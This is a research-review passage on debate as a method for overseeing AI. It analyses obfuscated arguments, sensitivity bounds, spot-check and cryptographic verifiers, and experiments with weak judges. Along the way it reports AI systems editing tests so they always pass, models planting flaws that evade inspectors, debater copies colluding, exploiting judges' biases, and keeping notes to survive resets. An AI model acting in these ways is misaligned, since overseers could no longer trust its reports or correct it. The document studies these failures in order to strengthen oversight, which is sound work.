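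With 99 papers per split and three splits, the tree ends in 970,299 claims. If the limit on *ρ* is 4, Bob catches a false answer in at least one run in 64 on average. The chance that he misses it in all *n* runs is at most (63/64)^*n*, which falls below 1% after 293 runs. People make 293 judgements instead of nearly a million. Alice answers 297 subclaims per run, or about 87,000 in total, which is less than a tenth of the 970,299 claims.

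The saving is polynomial because the number of splits usually grows with the logarithm of the question's length, which makes both the size of the tree and *ρ*^*d* powers of that length. With 99 papers per split and *ρ* = 4, *ρ*^*d* is about the size of the tree raised to the power 0.3.

These figures assume that people's answers are fixed. If a person accidentally gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 293 runs. Asking five people at the end of each run and taking the majority answer reduces this to about 0.3%, if their mistakes are independent, but takes five times as much human work. Someone also has to confirm that the agreed rule suits each claim. Li and colleagues assume that people can do this easily and leave it out of their count of human judgements.

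### What improved over prover-estimator debate

The new guarantee applies to each question separately, not just on average. In each run, a false answer to any question has at least a 1/*ρ*^*d* chance of losing, regardless of the results on the debaters' other questions.

Bob's work also becomes practical. The earlier bound was about 40 trillion operations for a debate with five subclaims per split, three splits and *ρ* = 2. In that debate, Bob now catches a false answer in at least one run in eight, so 35 runs are enough to catch it with 99% probability. In each run he solves three linear programs with five unknowns.

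A linear program of this kind can have up to 2^*q* constraints, one for each sensitive block, which would be too many for an arbitrary rule with 99 subclaims. But for a majority vote, the solution follows from symmetry, as in the example with 66 studies. The new protocol therefore works well for large collections of evidence, where the earlier bound was least useful.

Li and colleagues also claim that honesty is now a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. Bob's random choice works against any strategy Alice uses, so training no longer has to let him catch up whenever she changes it. They expect this to make training much more stable, but they have not tested it.

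The claim is exactly right for Alice if she has a stable argument, because honesty then wins every run. It is only approximately right for Bob, because if he knows which answer is false, he does better in a single run by picking it than by choosing at random. Over enough runs, random choice wins almost every time, so he has little to gain by departing from it.

If Alice has no stable argument, honesty may not be her best strategy. Suppose exactly 50 of 99 studies support the conclusion and the debate has one split. An honest Alice fails the sensitivity check and loses. If she claims instead that 66 studies support it, she passes, and Bob finds one of her 16 false answers in only 24% of runs. Rewards from single runs would therefore teach her to exaggerate the evidence on close questions, even when her conclusion is right. Developers could prevent this by rewarding her only if she wins every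 run in a batch. With 20 runs, her chance of succeeding by exaggerating falls to about 0.4%.

### Why no protocol can avoid the cost

The lower bound applies to the total number of questions Bob and the judge ask the human-judgement oracle. Li and colleagues treat an honest Bob and the judge as one checker that sees the whole tree, can talk to Alice without limit, and asks the oracle at most *m* questions. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) also combines the two, by letting the judge run the honest opponent internally and adding up their queries. Bob and the judge have fewer advantages in a real debate, so the checker's limits apply to them too.

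Suppose that Alice's claim is true and that every split in her argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*. The proof constructs a world in which the claim is false but the checker would probably not notice:

1. For each question at the end of the tree, take the probability that the checker asks it. These probabilities add up to at most *m*.
2. At the top split, draw a sensitive block at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights that define fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim is in the drawn block with probability at most 1/*ρ*. On average, then, at most a 1/*ρ* share of the checker's questions concern the block, and at least one block does no worse than this average.
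3. Choose such a block, then do the same within each of its subclaims, and continue down the tree. Each level divides the share by at least *ρ*. After *d* levels, the checker asks an average of at most *m*/*ρ*^*d* questions about the remaining set.
4. Now suppose people gave the opposite answer to every question in that set. The main claim would be false. If Alice says exactly what she said before, the checker can notice the difference only by asking a question from the set, which happens with probability at most *m*/*ρ*^*d*.

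A checker that is right at least 99% of the time in both worlds must accept the claim with probability at least 99% in the first and at most 1% in the second. These probabilities differ by at least 98 percentage points, so *m* must be at least 0.98*ρ*^*d*. With two-thirds majorities of 99 papers and three splits, the checker needs at least 58 questions. The protocol needs 293 when its limit is 4, which is at most about five times the minimum possible. For a contract of 1,024 passages that must all be acceptable, the checker needs at least 1,004 questions.

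In doubly-efficient debate, a person judged only one passage of that contract. This is consistent with the lower bound, because Bob first predicted what people would say about all 1,024 passages, and those predictions count toward the bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly show that a judge can settle a computation with a million logic gates by reading 23 bits of a debate, because one debater writes out the value of every gate and the other checks them all.

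The lower bound therefore limits how much work Bob can avoid, but people may still have to do very little. If Bob can make a million predictions, he can handle a fragile argument that ends in a million claims by checking each one. Questions remain out of reach only when their arguments are both too long for Bob to check in full and too fragile for him to check by sampling.

### What the lower bound assumes

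The proof assumes that all the questions at the end of the tree are different. If they were all the same, one human answer would settle the argument. Real arguments fall in between, since hundreds of claims may depend on whether one dataset is genuine. Bob could then need fewer questions than the bound.

The tree is also fixed, so the bound applies to one argument at a time. Alice may have a more stable argument for the same answer, but the bound doesn't measure how often she will have one.

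The theorem also assumes that people could answer any set of these questions the other way. This is reasonable if nothing is known about human judgement, but it doesn't hold for the primality example. Arithmetic determines whether 13 divides 221, and a checker can ignore the intervals and run the Miller-Rabin test. The theorem therefore doesn't show that obfuscated arguments about mathematics are unavoidable.

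Finally, the upper and lower bounds are close only if the splits are about equally sensitive. Suppose the sensitivities of three successive splits are 2, 2 and 50. If the protocol has a single limit of 50, a dishonest Alice could use the full limit at every split, so she is guaranteed to be caught in only one of 125,000 runs on average. Separate limits for each level would raise that to one in 200.

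Within these assumptions, the stability restriction is not specific to prover-estimator debate. Two protocols that work very differently both depend on fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists had already used to study how much of an untrusted proof a randomised verifier must read. Li and colleagues note that known results about combining Boolean functions also give a lower bound of order *ρ*^*d*. The 2018 theorem avoids the restriction only because it allows Bob exponentially many oracle queries.

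This makes the case for the restricted guarantees more credible, but it also means that better debate rules cannot extend them to the fragile arguments that are too long for Bob. To cover those arguments, researchers have to change the model.

### Using what Alice cannot do

Li and colleagues suggest that Bob might exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, since he can solve the same problems she can. Limiting her power is not enough by itself, because the dishonest Alice in the lower-bound proof only says what an honest Alice would say if people's answers were different. She needs no extra power to do this, and she may not know that she is wrong.

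*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) describes a related result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan for a single machine. No short proof system for arbitrary computations that query an oracle lets a verifier make far fewer queries than the computation makes, even if a dishonest prover has limited computing power.

A better protocol would have to use something the debaters know beyond people's answers at the end of the tree. For example, if Alice could use only subclaims whose truth both debaters can determine, Bob could pick the false one directly, as in the original form of debate. But it is hard to make her keep to such subclaims when other subclaims would help her hide an error. Such a protocol would be close to the one Barnes wanted, which would accept long arguments only if the debaters could quickly locate any flaw.

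### Knowing more about human judgement

Another approach is to assume that human answers follow a pattern. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would help.

Chen and colleagues show that if the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial over a finite number system, their verifier needs to ask only one question, however fragile the computation is. When the number system is large, two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point. A prover who changes one answer must change nearly all of them to keep the answers consistent with a low-degree polynomial, so a random question is likely to expose the lie.

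Chen and colleagues regard this as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. It suits databases, which people can extend into polynomials, better than human judgement, because a polynomial also has values at points that don't correspond to any question a person could answer. A rougher pattern, such as people usually accepting clauses with similar wording, would help Bob predict most answers, but a dishonest Alice whose argument is a conjunction needs only one exception.

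Goldwasser and Kalai instead have the oracle add a digital signature to each answer. Alice then can't repeat an answer from a different world, because she can't forge its signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a verifier can check a short proof of the whole computation without asking the oracle anything, even if a single answer decides the result. A database provider could sign its answers automatically. For human judgement, however, people would first have to answer every question the computation uses and sign each answer, which is work that debate is meant to save them.

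### Sending mathematical claims to a proof checker

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes requiring debaters to prove every mathematical subclaim in the proof-checking language Lean and to debate only the subclaims that depend on uncertain evidence. A proof with a million steps fails if one step is wrong, but a computer can check them all without human judgement. The number of steps then no longer adds to the sensitivity of the argument that people have to judge.

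A formal proof brings back the main drawback of doubly-efficient debate for the part of the argument it covers, because someone still has to find the complete proof and write it out. A person also has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original claim. For example, a correct proof that a program meets its specification is of little use if the specification omits what the user cares about.

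The proposal depends on the hope, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls optimistic, that all relevant problems either depend precisely on every subclaim, as mathematical proofs do, or rest on plenty of noisy evidence, as scientific findings do. The contract is a counterexample. One bad passage makes it unacceptable, and Lean cannot check it because only people can judge whether a passage is fair. Unless Alice has a more stable argument that the contract is sound, Bob still has to go through every passage.

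## Whether the remaining questions could be checked without debate

For debaters with limited computing power, the theorems cover questions whose arguments the debaters can write out in full and questions with stable arguments. A sceptic might reply that neither kind needs debate:

1. Researchers proposed debate for questions that people cannot check.
2. Each theorem for limited debaters adds a condition that questions must meet.
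3. Any question that meets the conditions has either an argument that people could check step by step or plenty of redundant evidence.
4. People could oversee such questions without debate.

If all of this is right, the theorems cover only questions that never needed debate.

### Which parts of the argument hold

The claim that each theorem adds a condition is only partly true. An argument now qualifies if either the debaters can write it out or it is stable and provable. Doubly-efficient debate already covered the first kind, and prover-estimator debate added some arguments that nobody has to write out in full. Li and colleagues then improved the guarantee for stable arguments without narrowing the class of problems.

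The sceptic is right that people with enough time could in principle check everything that remains. In all of these theorems, the correct answer follows from people's answers to small questions, and the number of small questions is normally polynomial. The 2018 theorem also covered questions with exponentially long arguments, which people could not settle in any realistic amount of time. The later theorems leave those out, along with questions that an AI answers correctly by a shortcut if it can find neither a complete argument nor a stable one.

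Without debate, a person with unlimited time may be able to check the answers to the remaining questions, but not with an amount of work anyone would be willing to do. Debate was also meant to reduce that work. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes training an AI to decide which laws a company has broken, based on hundreds of pages of records. An expert could check the answer by reading the records, but that is a lot of work for one training label.

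### Reading, spot checks and debate

Suppose an argument has a million steps, and a person needs one minute to judge each. Judging them all would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Labeling a thousand such arguments for training would take more than 8,000 years. If a debate over each argument left the person only one step to judge, the thousand labels would take about 17 hours.

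The sceptic can answer that the AI could write out the whole argument and a person could check steps at random instead of reading all of it. If a share *p* of the steps is wrong, *n* random checks all miss the errors with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The number of checks needed therefore depends on how many steps have to be wrong before the conclusion can be false. The table gives the number of human judgements needed for at least a 99% chance of catching a false conclusion.

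| What the person does | One wrong step is enough | 10,000 steps must be wrong | 250,000 steps must be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every step | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Checks steps at random | 990,000 | 459 | 17 |
| Judges a doubly-efficient debate | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Random checks work well when a false conclusion requires many errors, and the number of checks needed depends on the share of steps that are wrong, not on the length of the argument. They are nearly useless when a single error is enough to make the conclusion false. A person who checks 1,000 steps of a million-step argument has a one in a thousand chance of finding that error.

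In theory, a large penalty could make up for rare detection. If a lie succeeds 999 times in 1,000, the penalty must be at least 999 times the gain to remove the incentive to lie. But a system in training would receive this penalty only once in every thousand lies, so it might learn slowly. And if people mistakenly reject 1% of sound steps, an honest AI would trigger about ten false alarms in every 1,000 checks. Developers would have to recheck each alarm before applying the penalty.

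The figures for debate assume that Bob checks all million steps himself and reports any error he finds, and that people always answer the same question the same way. If their answers are noisy, the constant in the 2023 theorem implies about 20 million human judgements even in the easiest case, more than it takes to read the argument once. For a million-step argument, debate provably needs fewer human judgements than reading only if people answer consistently or someone finds a much tighter proof.

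Developers could also train a model to imitate a human checker and have it read every step instead of a person. If the checker is right 99.99% of the time, it flags about 100 sound steps in a million, and a person can look at those. But the checker may miss the step where Alice made an error. If developers keep the checker fixed while they train Alice, they reward her for any errors it misses, and she may learn to make more of them. Bob earns a reward for finding errors, so he can improve as Alice changes. A trained checker is also a second AI, so using one gives up the competition but still relies on an AI to find the error.

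### Replacing Bob with random numbers

For stable arguments, a second AI may be unnecessary. In the protocol from October 2026, Bob uses a linear program to pick subclaims at random, and Li and colleagues point out that he doesn't have to know whether Alice's answers are correct. This seems to imply, although they do not say so, that a judge with a computer and a source of random numbers could do Bob's job wherever the linear program is easy to solve.

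The remaining questions are often easy to check without debate, as with a majority vote. With five subclaims, a computer can list all 31 sets of answers that might be wrong together, whatever the rule. For a complicated rule with many more subclaims, the judge might need help from someone who understands the structure of the argument.

When the judge can replace Bob, the protocol becomes a spot check of one AI's argument. Its guarantee then does not depend on competition, which supports the sceptic's case. But the protocol is a better spot check than picking steps uniformly at random, for several reasons.

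Alice writes out only the branches that the judge selects, so nobody has to produce the whole argument. The judge also needs fewer human answers. In the tree with 99 papers per split and three splits, a sensitivity limit of 4 requires Alice to claim that at least 66 papers support each disputed claim. She therefore needs at least 17 wrong answers at each split to defend a false claim, so at least 17³, or 4,913, of the 970,299 answers at the bottom of the tree must be wrong (about 0.5%). A person who checked those answers uniformly at random would need about 900 checks for a 99% chance of finding an error, compared with 293 runs of the protocol.

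The difference between a uniform check and the protocol is larger when some subclaims matter more than others. In the example with the shared dataset, a uniform check tests the dataset only one time in 99, compared with one time in five under the protocol. If an argument is too fragile for sampling to work, the sensitivity check rejects it before sampling starts.

Bob is still useful if he knows more than the protocol requires. If he can recognise the false answer, he can point the judge to it, so that a person makes one judgement instead of 293. He could also object that Alice's 99 papers are not a fair selection. He gets no reward for that under the theorem, because one of its assumptions is that people can easily tell whether the agreed rule suits the claim.

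### Proofs from a single AI

Chen and colleagues designed their proofs, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, to work with one AI from the start. Their main condition is robustness: the conclusion must stay the same even if a share *ε* of the answers from the human-judgement oracle is wrong. Spot checks alone wouldn't be enough, because the AI could change its record after learning which entries the person wants to see, or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from the record. The most efficient of their protocols for robust computations prevents both with cryptography:

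1. The AI carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle, with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a hash of the record. This is a short string of digits that fixes the record's contents, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same hash.
3. It gives a short proof that a record with this hash leads to the claimed conclusion by correct steps. The method for such proofs dates from 1992.
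4. The verifier picks 2/*ε* entries at random. The AI reveals them, with evidence that they match the hash, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle. One mismatch is enough to reject the conclusion.

After step 3, only the recorded answers can be wrong. If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction *ε* of them must be wrong, so the probability that the checks find no wrong answer is at most about 13.5%. With *ε* at 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, however long the computation is. Repeating the protocol can make the probability of a miss arbitrarily small.

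Robust computations are also stable. Li and colleagues show that their fractional block sensitivity is at most about 1/*ε*. But a stable argument may not be robust, because changing one crucial answer can still overturn it, as in the example with the shared dataset. Even when both conditions hold, checking uniformly is less efficient than checking only the studies that Alice says support her conclusion. If she says that 66 of 99 studies support a conclusion and the conclusion is false, a uniform check finds one of her errors at least 17% of the time, while a check restricted to the 66 studies finds one at least 26% of the time.

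Like doubly-efficient debate, the single-AI proofs require the AI to carry out the whole computation. Their arguments must therefore be both complete and robust, while each kind of debate requires only a complete argument or a stable one. The verifier must also have a description of the computation in advance, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify tasks that people don't know how to carry out even in principle. In a debate about a tree of subclaims, however, Alice can choose the subclaims as she goes, as long as people accept the rule that combines them.

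If Alice's argument is unstable, she loses under the later debate protocols and the user may miss a correct answer, whereas the single-AI verifier may accept a false answer if a computation isn't robust. If a million recorded answers contain one decisive error, 200 random checks would find it only 0.02% of the time.

This matters even for a computation as simple as a majority vote. Chen and colleagues require a computation to be robust on every possible input, and a majority vote isn't robust when the studies split 50 to 49. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the input at hand, which allows clear majorities, but someone then has to know that the majority is clear. The verifier could solve this by having the AI prove a stronger statement, that at least 66 of the 99 studies support the conclusion. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the recorded answers must then be wrong.

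### Restoring the AI to an earlier state

Guan and colleagues replace the cryptography with resetting, which developers can do to an AI but not to an ordinary opponent. The developers save the AI's state just after it has worked out the record, ask it about one entry, restore the saved state, and ask about another. The AI cannot remember the earlier questions, so it cannot adapt its answers to them. Fresh copies of a debater serve the same purpose in cross-examination. The guarantee holds even against an AI with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the AI can store notes anywhere the developers don't reset.

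An experiment modelled on the handwritten-digit debates of 2018 tested the protocol. The oracle was a classifier that saw six pixels of an image and answered whether they looked like a given digit. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and took the majority answer. On 50 images, the computation used between 256 and about 67 million oracle questions, while the verifier needed a median of about 76. The chance of accepting a false result was at most about one in a trillion.

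Checking 76 random answers can give this much certainty only if a false result requires at least about 30% of the answers to be wrong. The experiment therefore shows how little checking is needed in such cases, but not how common they are. The verifier also had to process the description of each computation beforehand. Not counting that step, it was faster than running the computation directly only when there were more than about seven million questions. For the largest computations, the AI's side took about 60 times as long as running them directly.

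### Fragile arguments still need an opponent

The single-AI proofs support the sceptic's case for questions with plenty of redundant evidence. They don't help with a contract that a single unfair passage would make unacceptable.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that depends on every human answer being right would not mean much. They propose taking the majority of several people's answers, which protects against accidental mistakes but does little against an AI that falsifies the record. Suppose five people judge each of 1,024 passages, giving 5,120 answers. The AI can hide a bad passage by falsifying three of the five answers about it, or 0.06% of the total. Random checks would have to cover about 4,000 answers to have a 99% chance of finding a falsified one, which is about four times the work of having one person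 read the contract.

More human answers can't remove this fragility, because it comes from the question itself. Doubly-efficient debate still needs only one human judgement, because Bob goes through the whole contract himself. A single AI can't reduce the number of human judgements in the same way. Chen and colleagues, citing the proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, explain that the verifier has to check essentially all the answers when one wrong answer can change the result and nothing is known about the oracle.

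The sceptic's conclusion is therefore wrong for fragile arguments that are short enough for an AI to recheck but too long for people to read. This range could be wide, because an AI system may routinely make a million predictions, while a million human judgements take years.

In exchange, the user has to trust that one of the two AIs is honest. Guan and colleagues object that people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any AI. If both debaters are copies of one model and have learned not to expose each other, the judge sees no objection and approves the contract. A random check of a robust argument doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report an error.

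Signed oracle answers let the user trust the signer instead of an opponent, and they also work for fragile arguments. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* gives the example of an AI that designs a drug and needs laboratory tests to show that the molecule has the claimed properties. If the laboratory signs each result, the user only has to trust the laboratory. For a long contract, signatures still don't reduce the human work.

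### How little a judge has to read

The sceptic's argument is about human effort, and *Debate is efficient with your time* measures one part of that effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right answer when one debater is honest.

To decide whether a string of a million binary digits contains an odd number of 1s, a judge working alone has to read every digit, because any one of them can change the answer. In a debate, Alice writes out every intermediate result of the count, and Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge then reads only Bob's pointer, which is about 22 bits long, and the three bits needed to check that step.

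If a circuit of *s* logic gates solves a problem, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. Choosing bits at random doesn't help much. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, even a judge who does this and accepts a one-in-three chance of error must read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

The same method shortens the judge's work in other debates. After the debaters finish, Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have done to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one that is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method to reach their logarithmic bound for all of PSPACE.

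The bound assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Counting the 1s doesn't require this, because Alice and Bob can each go through the string once. The same is true whenever the circuit is small enough to run in full, a case that doubly-efficient debate already covers. For the harder problems in PSPACE, Alice and Bob first have to play the original debate perfectly, and shortening the judge's reading doesn't make that easier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters as an open problem.

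The measure also counts all bits equally, though some take more human time to supply than others. A computer can read a pointer and check a logic gate, so the 25 bits in the example take no human time. A person may need an hour to decide whether a clause is fair, even though the answer is a single bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how questions to human judgement would change the total.

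## Whether real questions and real models meet the new conditions

The theorems hold if an argument is stable, Alice can answer her own subclaims, Bob knows roughly what she knows, and training leads both of them to play well. No proof can show how often real questions and models meet these conditions. If they often do, debate loses little from the restrictions, but if stable arguments are rare or models cannot find them, the newer guarantees cover few questions that people would want to ask.

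### The same program, two claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* predicts that arguments will be stable wherever many pieces of uncertain evidence decide a question. Its main example is the question of whether most published studies find that a drug works. If two thirds of them do, *ρ* is about 4.

Software with broad tests looks similar, but how much the tests show depends on the claim. A few bad tests don't matter if Alice claims that her program works on most inputs, but a single security hole makes her wrong if she claims there are none, and the program could pass a thousand tests without revealing it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models plant flaws of this kind. Each model altered a program so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong output on one input the model had chosen. Other models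 then inspected the code. Even against the weakest inspectors, the strongest models did not win much more than half the time, and human readers would often have found the flaws obvious. But one flaw got past all but three of the inspecting models, and the original tests, by design, caught none of the flaws.

Long proofs and other chains of necessary steps are unstable for the same reason as the contract. Christiano's translation example is harder to classify. Suppose a model learns a language from a large collection of untranslated texts. It may translate well because only one reading of each word fits all the texts. Together the texts provide plenty of evidence for that reading, but a single sentence provides little, since its meaning depends on how one translates all the other words. A judge who doesn't know the language can't check the pieces one at a time. Barnes, who raised this example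 in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, thought such cases might be relatively rare.

Alice needs only one stable argument, and she loses on average with unstable ones, so training should push her to look for a stable one. Debate may therefore be able to handle a claim even if the obvious argument for it is fragile. There seems to be no published estimate of how often stable arguments exist for any type of question.

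### Evidence that shares a flaw

Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a conclusion, and each of the 66 has a 5% chance of being wrong. At least 17 have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is below one in 50 million. But if all 66 used the same dataset, and the 5% is the chance that the dataset is faulty, there is a 5% chance that all of them are wrong, so 66 studies give no more protection against error than one.

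The corrected definition of stability already allows errors to occur together. The problem is the rule that turns subclaims into a conclusion. A person can correctly confirm that each of 66 studies reports an effect, but the debate then establishes only that most studies favour the drug, which may still not work.

An honest Alice can fix this by adding the subclaim that the shared dataset is genuine. Each such subclaim raises *ρ* by 1. With ten shared assumptions at every split, *ρ* goes from about 4 to about 14, and over three splits *ρ*^*d* goes from about 60 to about 2,700. This adds significant work, but the total is still far less than checking a tree with a million claims would take.

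A dishonest Alice will leave out the shared assumption, so someone else has to notice it. Brown-Cohen and Irving posed as an open question whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can accurately tell if they are independent.

Sometimes this should be feasible. A single shared flaw has to affect at least 17 of the 66 studies to overturn the majority. If exactly 17 share a dataset, about 6% of all pairs of studies share it, so a person who compares 71 random pairs has a 99% chance of finding a match. This works if both studies name the dataset, but fails if they use different data and the same method of measurement, which nobody has yet realised is flawed.

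Five copies of one model may agree only because they share a mistake, so evidence from AI systems needs particular care. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites work by Estornell and Liu in which debates among similar models could converge on a shared majority view. Tests have the same weakness if Alice writes them, since she may misunderstand the task in the same way when she does it and when she writes the tests. She may also cheat. Li and colleagues mention that AI systems in slightly misconfigured programming environments often edit the tests so that they always pass.

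### How accurate Alice has to be

Provability requires Alice to answer every subclaim correctly, which no language model does. In the October 2026 protocol's example with 99 papers per split, the judge needs 293 runs, and one loss is enough to reject an answer.

Suppose an honest Alice gets one subclaim in a thousand wrong, and her errors stay within the sensitivity limit. In each run she may have to defend an error at any of three levels, so she loses about one run in 330. Over 293 runs she would lose at least once about half the time, and the judge would then reject a correct answer.

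Developers could tolerate a few losses by an honest Alice, since a lying Alice loses at least one run in 64 on average. They would need more runs to tell the two apart, and the difference in their loss rates disappears once the honest Alice gets about half a percent of her subclaims wrong. A model could be very good by ordinary standards and still have an error rate that high.

### What Bob has to know

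Prover-estimator debate assumes that Bob has access to what Alice knows. Irving called this "some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant", a condition that has to keep holding as the debaters change. Two copies of one model meet this condition at first, but may stop meeting it if developers train each copy for its own role, as Guan and Hou did. Alice may also learn things during her work that Bob doesn't see. If she tests hundreds of subgroups, for example, a Bob who reads only the finished paper won't know which analyses found nothing. Letting Bob read her working notes helps, as long as the notes are complete.

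The protocols depend on this condition to different degrees. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob can redo the whole procedure, so he has to predict human answers but doesn't need to share Alice's insights. In the protocol of October 2026, he picks subclaims by a formula. Prover-estimator debate relies on the condition most, because Bob's probabilities have to withstand whatever Alice knows. But in all of them, Bob is less likely to spot that Alice's 66 studies share a dataset if he knows the field less well than she does.

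Developers could measure the match directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having both models read an argument step by step and comparing the probabilities they give to each claim. The paper proposes this as a way to get Bob's estimates, but large, systematic differences would also be a warning that one model has information the other lacks.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they believed. This is some evidence for the original claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, arguing against their beliefs could lead models to produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments. The experiment also measured persuasion, and a debater can fail to persuade a judge even if the opponent never finds the error in its argument.

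### Experiments with weaker judges

Most experiments instead vary the gap between the debaters and the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the text under discussion, while Kenton and colleagues found weak or no gains when the judge had all the information.

Engels and colleagues measured how oversight changes as this gap grows. Two debaters argued for opposing answers over three rounds, and models of varying ability judged them. The debates covered 20 questions from each of four datasets. The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about 10 games in 11. On three of the datasets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

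From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across a 400-point gap in general ability. A judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, so debate adds almost nothing at that gap, even though the estimates for their three other oversight games were only between 9% and 14%. The debate figure is an extrapolation, because the models in the debates spanned only about 275 points. It also doesn't cover debates in which Alice is stronger than Bob.

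*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models and harder tasks: 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution and no critic responds. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points. In the other two, it made no measurable difference.

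The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. They also found that removing the rebuttals changed nothing, so a single critique gave almost all the benefit. This is useful for checking code with little compute, but it is weak evidence about debate theory, where the gain is supposed to come from following a dispute through many splits.

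AI judges may also be poor substitutes for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that human judges improved, especially when they had been less confident, while the effect on weaker models ranged from significant gains to losses. An experiment with AI judges could therefore understate how well debate works with human judges.

### Whether training finds the honest strategies

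The experiment by Guan and Hou appears to be the only published attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, on questions about long passages. Larger models stood in for the human judge. The smallest Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60% during up to 100 rounds of training, and the corresponding Alice earned mostly negative rewards. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob gave each one a probability near 50% despite having access to the passage.

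Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory don't automatically produce good behaviour in training, and argue that the failure is not just a matter of scale. Their evidence that scale isn't the only cause is thin. The smallest Alice hardly changed from the model they started with, so the experiment can't show where training would have led if Alice had learned anything. The debates were also shallow, and nobody measured obfuscation. Slow runs were part of the problem, since the largest model took four days for 120 rounds.

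The protocol's rewards could also be hard to learn from. With *ρ* = 4 and three splits, the reward *w* for a truthful opening is 1/256 of the stake in the last round. If Alice disputes a subclaim to which Bob correctly gives 90%, her reward in that round typically swings by 0.3 of the stake, or about 77 times *w*. Reducing these swings to the size of *w* would require averaging over nearly 6,000 debates.

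Models have been trained successfully with simpler forms of debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained through debate, with an AI giving the feedback, did less reward hacking, which means earning high ratings without doing the task well. It leaves "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic check, to future work, though it says oversight methods would be most valuable there. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of the theory. That seems right, because a theorem about equilibrium gives developers little assurance if they can't tell whether training will reach the equilibrium.

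### Errors that people share

Every theorem so far takes human answers as the standard of correctness. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what happens if people have a systematic bias, such as rating claims with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can word them to exploit the bias. If Bob gives the true probabilities, the human contradicts him at the end. If he predicts the biased answers instead, his probabilities may be inconsistent with each other, because biased answers need not be consistent, and Alice gains from the inconsistency.

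Irving agreed that this is a big issue. He described debate as a shortcut for a much larger process in which people answer every question in the tree. One can then ask whether the full process would give safe results, even with small changes, and separately whether training on debates gives the same results. Systematic bias can spoil the full process itself. Irving's example was AI safety research, which many organisations plan to automate and supervise with such methods. People like to believe that a new safety scheme will work, so they may approve too many.

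Stability offers some protection, but less than it seems to. In the tree with 99 papers per split, wrong answers to about 0.5% of the claims at the bottom can reverse the conclusion if they fall in the worst places. Random mistakes would almost never fall in those places, but mistakes from a bias that Alice knows about might, because she chooses the questions.

A person who read the whole argument without debate would have the same biases, so they are no reason to prefer reading. But the biases do limit what any of the guarantees can establish. Irving thought some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of systematic error, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lists this among the areas that need work.

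### Experiments that could find the problem

No experiment described here directly tests whether language models can hide errors from equally capable opponents, or how often they can find stable arguments. Irving wrote in 2025 that studies since the original debate experiments had been too underpowered in various ways to detect obfuscation. One reason is small samples. If obfuscated arguments came up on one question in 50, about two-thirds of 20-question sets would contain none. Short debates are also a problem, since three short rounds give Alice few places to hide an error.

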